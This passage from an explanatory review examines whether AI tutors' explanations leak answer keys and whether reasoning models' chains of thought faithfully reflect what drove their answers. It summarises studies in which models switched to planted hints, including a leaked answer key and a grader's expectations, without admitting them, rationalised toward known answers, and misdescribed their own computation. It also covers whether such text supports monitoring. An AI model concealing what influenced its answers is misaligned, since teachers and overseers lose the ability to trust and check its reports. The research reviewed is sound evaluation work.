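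All these results come from one small model and questions with short numeric answers, which are easy to copy and check. A proof or a debugging argument has no single final value that a model can produce on demand, so researchers would need another way to decide whether it had passed. Shen and colleagues also did not assess how well the explanations teach. Explanations written with the answer key may have been clearer or more confusing to a child, but that would not change the area.

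### An answer can steer text without appearing in it

The masked result does not show that the model derived its answers from the questions. A detective novelist can avoid giving away the ending in the first chapter and still choose every clue with it in mind. To detect this kind of influence, researchers must measure whether knowing the answer makes the text easier to predict, whereas masking measures whether the text makes the answer easier to predict.

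Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, did this for reasoning that models wrote after seeing both a question and its answer. At each point in the text, they calculated how uncertain the model was about the next piece, with and without the answer in view:

average over the text of [H(next piece | question, text so far) − H(next piece | question, answer, text so far)]

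H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If knowing the answer makes the next piece much easier to predict, the difference is large. Even reasoning that doesn't rely on the answer may score above zero, because it leads to the answer. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores, using reasoning written without the answer as the low end and a plain copy of the answer as the high end.

A model first connected each question to its answer with no special instructions, and the dependence score was 47.5. When told not to reveal the answer until the end, the model wrote text that shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but the dependence score rose to 52.5. A sterner version of the instruction gave a score of 52.7.

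Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they are trying not to. The model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The measurements show that the dependence rose, but they don't identify the cause. Text that carefully approaches an answer without stating it might just be easier to predict for anyone who knows the answer.

Shen and colleagues' instruction to write as if deriving the answer resembles these instructions, so it may have strengthened the key's influence while keeping the number hidden. The tasks were quite different, though. Peng and colleagues measured a different small model, using general questions that people had asked chatbots, many of which had long answers.

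The dependence fell when the model first wrote a skeleton of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5", and then wrote the reasoning from it. The dependence score dropped to 33.3, even though the model could see the answer at both stages. A tutoring plan that lists operations without their results might have a similar effect, and would also make it harder for the tutor to copy a result into a question. But a reviewer could no longer check the results by reading the plan.

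The researchers also trained models on reasoning written to reach known answers. One model's score on a set of competition maths problems fell from 70.0% before training to 33.3% afterwards. With the best version of the skeleton method, it fell only to 44.2%. Peng and colleagues think some of the drop came from a lack of comparable maths in the training data, which seems likely because even the best version lowered the score so much. They also think the models learned a confident, direct style that works only when the answer is already known. Students who read polished derivations might pick up a similar style, but the study did not test this on students.

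A model may also settle on an answer before it writes anything. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used a model's internal activity before it began writing its reasoning to predict, better than chance, whether it would rationalise an answer suggested in the prompt.

### Taking away what the tutor does not need

If instructions to hide an answer are unreliable, a developer can withhold part of the answer from the tutor. Khanmigo uses a separate program to check the maths behind each reply. This program used to check the student's work and also work out the remaining steps to the solution. In a test between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy limited it to the work the student had already done. Khanmigo then gave away the answer half as often, and its maths stayed as accurate as before. The announcement does not include how often Khanmigo gave away answers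 before the change, so the practical benefit could be large or small.

This is compatible with the masked test, in which the key did not make the explanations reveal the answer any earlier. The audited tutor was supposed to write a complete explanation ending with the answer, so it could not give away too many steps, and the test measured only how soon a reader could reach the answer. Khanmigo is supposed to stop and let the student continue, and a tutor that has the remaining steps in front of it can give away one step too many.

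Withholding too much of the solution would bring back the errors that led Khan Academy to supply solutions. How much to withhold probably depends on the turn. To check a student's second step, a tutor needs a correct second step but rarely needs the fifth.

### Trajectories with a fixed destination

Al-Hossami and Bunescu give the model the student's misconception before it writes a reasoning trajectory, and the last step of the trajectory has to contradict that misconception. The model is therefore given its endpoint in advance, like a tutor with an answer key.

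The trajectory can still be valid. Mathematicians often guess a theorem before they prove it, and this doesn't weaken the proof. If every step follows from the ones before, a student can rely on the argument however the model produced it. But a valid trajectory is not evidence that the model reached the conclusion by those steps, or that it would have found the misconception by itself.

A hidden answer key makes a correct final answer weaker evidence that the steps were sound. When a model solves a problem without a key, a right answer is some evidence for its steps, because faulty steps usually lead to a wrong answer. A model that already knew the answer could have reached it through faulty steps as well. The contradiction at the end of a debugging trajectory is similarly weak evidence for the steps that lead to it.

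The leaps in the `count_words` and `top_k` trajectories fit this pattern, because each reached a true conclusion that the argument needed next. Models also make such leaps when no conclusion is set in advance, so the supplied misconception may not have caused these. Still, a reviewer with little time should probably look hardest at the steps just before the contradiction, where a forced connection would most help the model reach it.

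A reviewer could also use masking here by giving a second model every step except the last, hiding the misconception and the student's code, and asking what follows. If the second model can't reach the missing conclusion, the earlier steps may not be enough to prove it. The code has to be hidden along with the answer key because a capable model could otherwise work out the conclusion from either one and ignore the steps.

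Researchers could run a similar test by replacing the wrong answer key with a wrong diagnosis. They would enter a misconception that the student's program shows no sign of, and see whether the model objects or writes a fluent trajectory anyway. In the audit, the tutor ended on the planted number in 27% of cases, even though the model could have caught the error by doing the sum. A wrong diagnosis is harder to catch, as the `square_average` example showed.

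## Reasoning models' own thinking text: what faithfulness tests found

Suppose a teacher using Al-Hossami and Bunescu's debugging tool opens the panel with the model's chain of thought and reads that the model ruled out a typing slip before diagnosing a misconception about the order of operations. The teacher will naturally take this as the reason for the diagnosis.

Researchers have tested whether chains of thought can be trusted, mostly with exam questions. They plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They damage or cut the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. They also compare the steps that look important with the steps that actually changed the answer.

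The first two methods became popular in 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged prompts so that the correct option always had the same letter, and found that models came to favor that letter without ever mentioning the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that this lowered accuracy by up to 36%. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

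### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with a hint that favours a particular option. If it switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete account of the answer should mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models switched to the hinted option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

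In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs. All the hints pointed to a wrong answer. One hint, which only moved that answer to the first position, rarely worked. The other five produced 10,276 switches. Young classified the chains of thought both with Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge and with keyword rules combined with a panel of three other models.

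| Source of the hinted answer | Switches | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by rules and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags around the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader that expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

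By the Sonnet judge's count, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the score was higher because the new hints were more explicit and the judge's criterion was broader, and that the model itself may also have changed. The 39% figure therefore reflects one set of hints and one way of judging, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a fixed property of the model.

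The low rate in the first row may be partly due to chance. Young ran each question without a hint only once per model, and a model's answer to a hard question may change on a second run anyway. If it changes to the hinted option by chance, there is no influence to acknowledge. Such changes would make up a larger share of the 650 cases in the first row than of the 3,232 in the last.

If the effect is real, though, it matters for live AI tutors. A tutor that diagnosed a misconception in its second message still has that message in its context when it writes the sixth. It may stick to the diagnosis because it already made it, while the teacher may see only reasons in the panel that look newly worked out.

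The results in the professor row depend heavily on the definition of "acknowledged". The keyword rules accept a phrase like "the professor believes", while the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that notes the professor's opinion and then argues for the same option from biology would pass under the keyword rules but might fail under the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, counts 883 professor cases with that split and only two with the reverse. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by one method and seventh by the other. Young concludes that researchers can't meaningfully compare published rates from studies that used different classifiers.

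### What the finished answer leaves out

A teacher who reads only the finished answer sees even fewer signs of the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where the same models chose the hinted answer. Such words appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking text in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

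The models differed widely in how often they used a hint-related word in their thinking text but not in their answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used one in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B used one in the thinking text alone in only 19.6% of cases.

Some of the search words, such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", are ordinary and could easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning unrelated to a hint, which would inflate the share of texts that seem to acknowledge it. But the words for the stolen answer key, such as "unauthorized" and "leaked", are distinctive, and there the share found only in the thinking text was even higher, at 62.7%. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer, so a model that gave a short reply without mentioning the hint may have been following that instruction rather than concealing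 the hint.

This result supports showing teachers the panel in a tutoring tool. If something odd in the prompt, such as a wrong entry in an answer bank, has influenced a draft, the teacher is much more likely to find it in the panel than in the message to the student.

### Damaging a step

The second kind of test checks whether the text influences the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran an editing experiment like that of Somov and colleagues, but on free-form chains of thought. For questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, they changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The changed step might contain a 7 in place of a 2, or a confident statement that a wrong option is right.

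The model then either reached the right answer anyway, with or without mentioning the mistake, or followed the mistake to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

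Gemma and Llama followed the damaged text more often on harder questions. This was also true within the exam questions, where Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The DeepSeek model, which learned from the output of a larger reasoning model, followed the damaged text much less often, and its rate did not rise steadily with difficulty.

The figure for hard puzzles is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and put the rate for these puzzles at 24%. The automatic labels gave a higher rate, 44%, because the software had marked some correct answers wrong. The order of the three sets of questions stayed the same.

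Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of damage. But the type of damage made a large difference in at least one case: on long arithmetic problems, Gemma went wrong 64.5% of the time after a changed number and 18.6% after a misleading sentence. A damaged step seems to matter most when the model needs that step to continue.

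A model that ignores the damage may have detected the mistake or had another way to reach the answer, so the result doesn't prove that the text played no part in its answer. Similarly, a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 won't be misled by a slip in someone's written working. Jia and Mu's test shows only whether the text constrains what comes next, and they accept that the original text could still be an accurate account of how the model solved the problem.

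Most of the mathematics in school tutoring is easy for current models, so the calculations in the panel may have little influence on the dialogue. Working out what a student believes is harder, as the errors of Al-Hossami and Bunescu's diagnostic tool showed. If the pattern in the table extends to this kind of task, the model's weighing of one diagnosis against another may be the part of the panel that affects the dialogue, though none of these studies tested this.

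### Finding the steps that mattered

A chain of thought can run to hundreds of steps, and a teacher will want to find the few that decided the matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured whether a reader could do so from the text. At each step, they had the model finish the problem 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change that it makes:

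importance = (share reaching the original answer after the step) − (share reaching it before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first time, it referred to the setup in general, and the share did not change. The second time, it referred to the coordinates of one point, then found a sign error, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look similar, but the first has an importance of zero and the second has an importance of 0.42.

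In the main set of maths problems, only 1.8% of the steps written by the small model Qwen3-1.7B were important, meaning that they changed the share by a clear margin of more than 0.1. Du and colleagues then asked other models to pick out these steps from the text. The best model did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

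Training the judges for the task helped mainly with failed solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges rated most important, 55–60% were right picks when the solution had ended in a wrong answer, but only 8–16% were when it had ended in a correct one. Failed solutions often went wrong at the very end, where the model simply stated an answer, and such steps are easy to spot.

These judges were language models, and a good teacher might do better, especially on a short text about a familiar error. A step that scores zero for importance may also be logically necessary. For example, a correct calculation scores zero if the model would have written it in all 50 continuations, but the argument still needs it. So a teacher checking whether the reasoning is valid shouldn't skip steps that score zero.

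Du and colleagues also used their measure to test the effect of a hint. They gave the model 100 stories about moral conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. With a hint that favoured one verdict, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained an important step. Its verdict was mostly fixed before it wrote anything. Al-Hossami and Bunescu's tool supplies the misconception in the prompt, so any passage in the panel about whether the student has that misconception could likewise have no effect on the output.

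### Poor explanation, useful evidence

Barez and colleagues argue from results like these that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation of a model's answer. They consider it faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and the text discloses all the relevant causes. They complain that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model.

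Hidden hints are only part of their case. They also describe silent corrections, in which a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16 and then calmly uses the right value, 13, in a later line. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. In another example, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on something like a table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done it, the model described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. (This is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model gave that description afterwards, in reply to a question.)

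Barez and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because a model does many computations in parallel but writes its text one step at a time, so the text can describe at most part of what happened.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) takes an opposing view of the same findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepts that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but considers complete faithfulness a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need. It proposes treating the text more as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan than as a story about its reasoning. The practical question is then whether the scratchpad contains enough information to monitor the model, and METR's experiments suggest that it might.

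Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, according to Du and colleagues' summary of findings from METR and from Scott Emmons and colleagues' *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Similarly, a person can misreport how they added 36 and 59, but will find it hard to multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper without showing their real working. The results for Gemma and Llama partly support this idea, since the damaged text had more influence on harder questions. The support is only partial because a text can influence the answer and still omit something else that influenced it.

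The two sides disagree less than a reader would expect from their papers' titles. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication, because an expert can verify and debug the steps. They also accept that a chain of thought can give enough insight for a particular task without matching the model's computation one to one. In their example, a model reaches a medical diagnosis by copying similar examples but explains it from textbook knowledge. The explanation may still help a doctor check the diagnosis, but they worry that the doctor will trust the model too much next time. A teacher who checks an AI tutor's reasoning on its merits is in the same position as the doctor.

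### Omission and distortion

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to Barez and colleagues. They argue that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any readable summary leaves things out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small Llama and Gemma models, finding that at least 80% of the texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer.

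They then applied other tests to the texts that had failed. In one, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer. A second test, which replaced the whole text with three dots, found weaker evidence that the texts mattered. With the professor hint, it changed the smallest Llama's answer in roughly 20–40% of cases, and usually in fewer than 20% for the other two models. A text can therefore be unfaithful by one measure, faithful by another and doubtful by a third. An older measure has also been questioned. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines Lanham and colleagues' test of how far a model depends on its text, and its title suggests that the test may partly measure how good the model is at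 the questions.

Their most interesting experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. The hint may act directly, or it may change the text, which then changes the answer. To isolate the second route, they removed the hint from the prompt but kept the text that the model had written under its influence:

indirect effect = average of [p(question, text written with the hint) − p(question, text written without it)]

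Here p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The swap resembles the masked test in the answer-key audit. With the professor hint, the effect was clearly different from zero for every model and every set of questions, so the texts had some influence on the answers. But because the texts did not mention the professor, a reader would not have learned that the professor was involved.

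Another of their arguments is weaker. They generated many texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, it was close to 90%, which they take as a sign that the model was leaving things out for lack of space. But repeated attempts raise this figure for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If each text had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 independent attempts would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A teacher normally sees only one text. For two subtler hints, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

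People can also try to judge faithfulness by reading. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled 1,183 chains of thought. Nobody can observe the model's real reasoning, so the experts relied on visible signs, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. They called the text unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers (23%) and 204 of the 393 wrong ones (52%). The labels may partly reflect bad reasoning in general, so it is uncertain how well they measure faithfulness. The same signs could still help a reviewer find errors, because the experts called the text unfaithful about twice as often when the answer was wrong.

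### Predicting errors from the written reason

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, built an error detector on this basis. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, read transcripts of school mathematics lessons and labelled what the teacher was doing in each utterance. The six possible labels included "restating" (repeating a student's words) and "pressing for reasoning". The models also had to write a short reason for each label, which produced 30,300 labels with reasons for about 10,500 different utterances. Trained educators had already labelled the same transcripts, so the researchers knew which of the models' labels were right.

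They then trained a simple program to use the words of each reason, without the utterance, to predict whether the label was right. The program counted the words in each reason, gave rarer words more weight, and combined the votes of 100 decision trees. The researchers trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 6,110 labels, which came from different lessons.

The checker was right 81.1% of the time. Of the labels it accepted, 80.7% were correct, and it accepted 85.4% of all the correct ones. These figures imply that about 54% of the models' labels were correct to begin with, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 54%. They also imply that in a batch of 100 labels, the checker would flag 43, of which 35 would be wrong, and accept 11 other wrong ones, so it would catch about three quarters of the wrong labels.

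The program may succeed partly by recognising the label. A reason that contains "verbatim" almost certainly belongs to "restating", and if models usually get that label right, the program can accept it without having learned to judge the quality of the reason. Performance was much worse within the subtler categories. A program trained only on "pressing for reasoning" scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for all the labels together. The study also covers only the models' false alarms, because a model that overlooked a teaching move wrote no reason to check.

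The reasons given for wrong labels tended to be longer and to contain more words like "might" and "could". Reasons for correct labels contained slightly more words like "because" (0.18 per 100 words, against 0.12). The researchers interpret the hedging as the model expressing uncertainty, which is plausible on average. In their own example, however, the model is reporting a teacher's explanation that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. Counting words can't separate hedging in the lesson from the model's doubt about its label.

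None of this requires the reasons to be faithful, and Ahtisham and colleagues do not assume they are. An ambiguous utterance makes a wrong label more likely and a clear reason harder to write, so a vague reason can accompany an error even if it did not help cause it. Similarly, an examiner can often tell from a long, vague justification that a student guessed, without believing that the justification describes how the student chose the answer.

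A model's stated reason can also show that its label is wrong. In one case, a model labelled an utterance "restating" and explained that the teacher had repeated part of what a student said but changed the words. Restating means keeping the words, so anyone who knows the definition can see the error, whether the model wrote the reason before, during or after its decision.

A developer could train a similar detector on the reasons that a tutor gives for its diagnoses, but would need many diagnoses that people had already checked, and might have to retrain the detector for each new model. The original detector scored above 0.85 on labels from GPT-5 and o3, but 0.75 on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose wrong reasons sounded more like its right ones. Ahtisham and colleagues expect this problem to become more widespread as models write more fluently.

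The benefit depends on how common errors are. The reviewers of KMP-Bench rejected only 7.6% of the outlines. If a detector worked as well there as it did on the classroom labels, it would flag about 19 of every 100 outlines, of which only six would be bad. Reviewers who read only the flagged outlines would have far less to read, but they would miss about two bad outlines in every 100.
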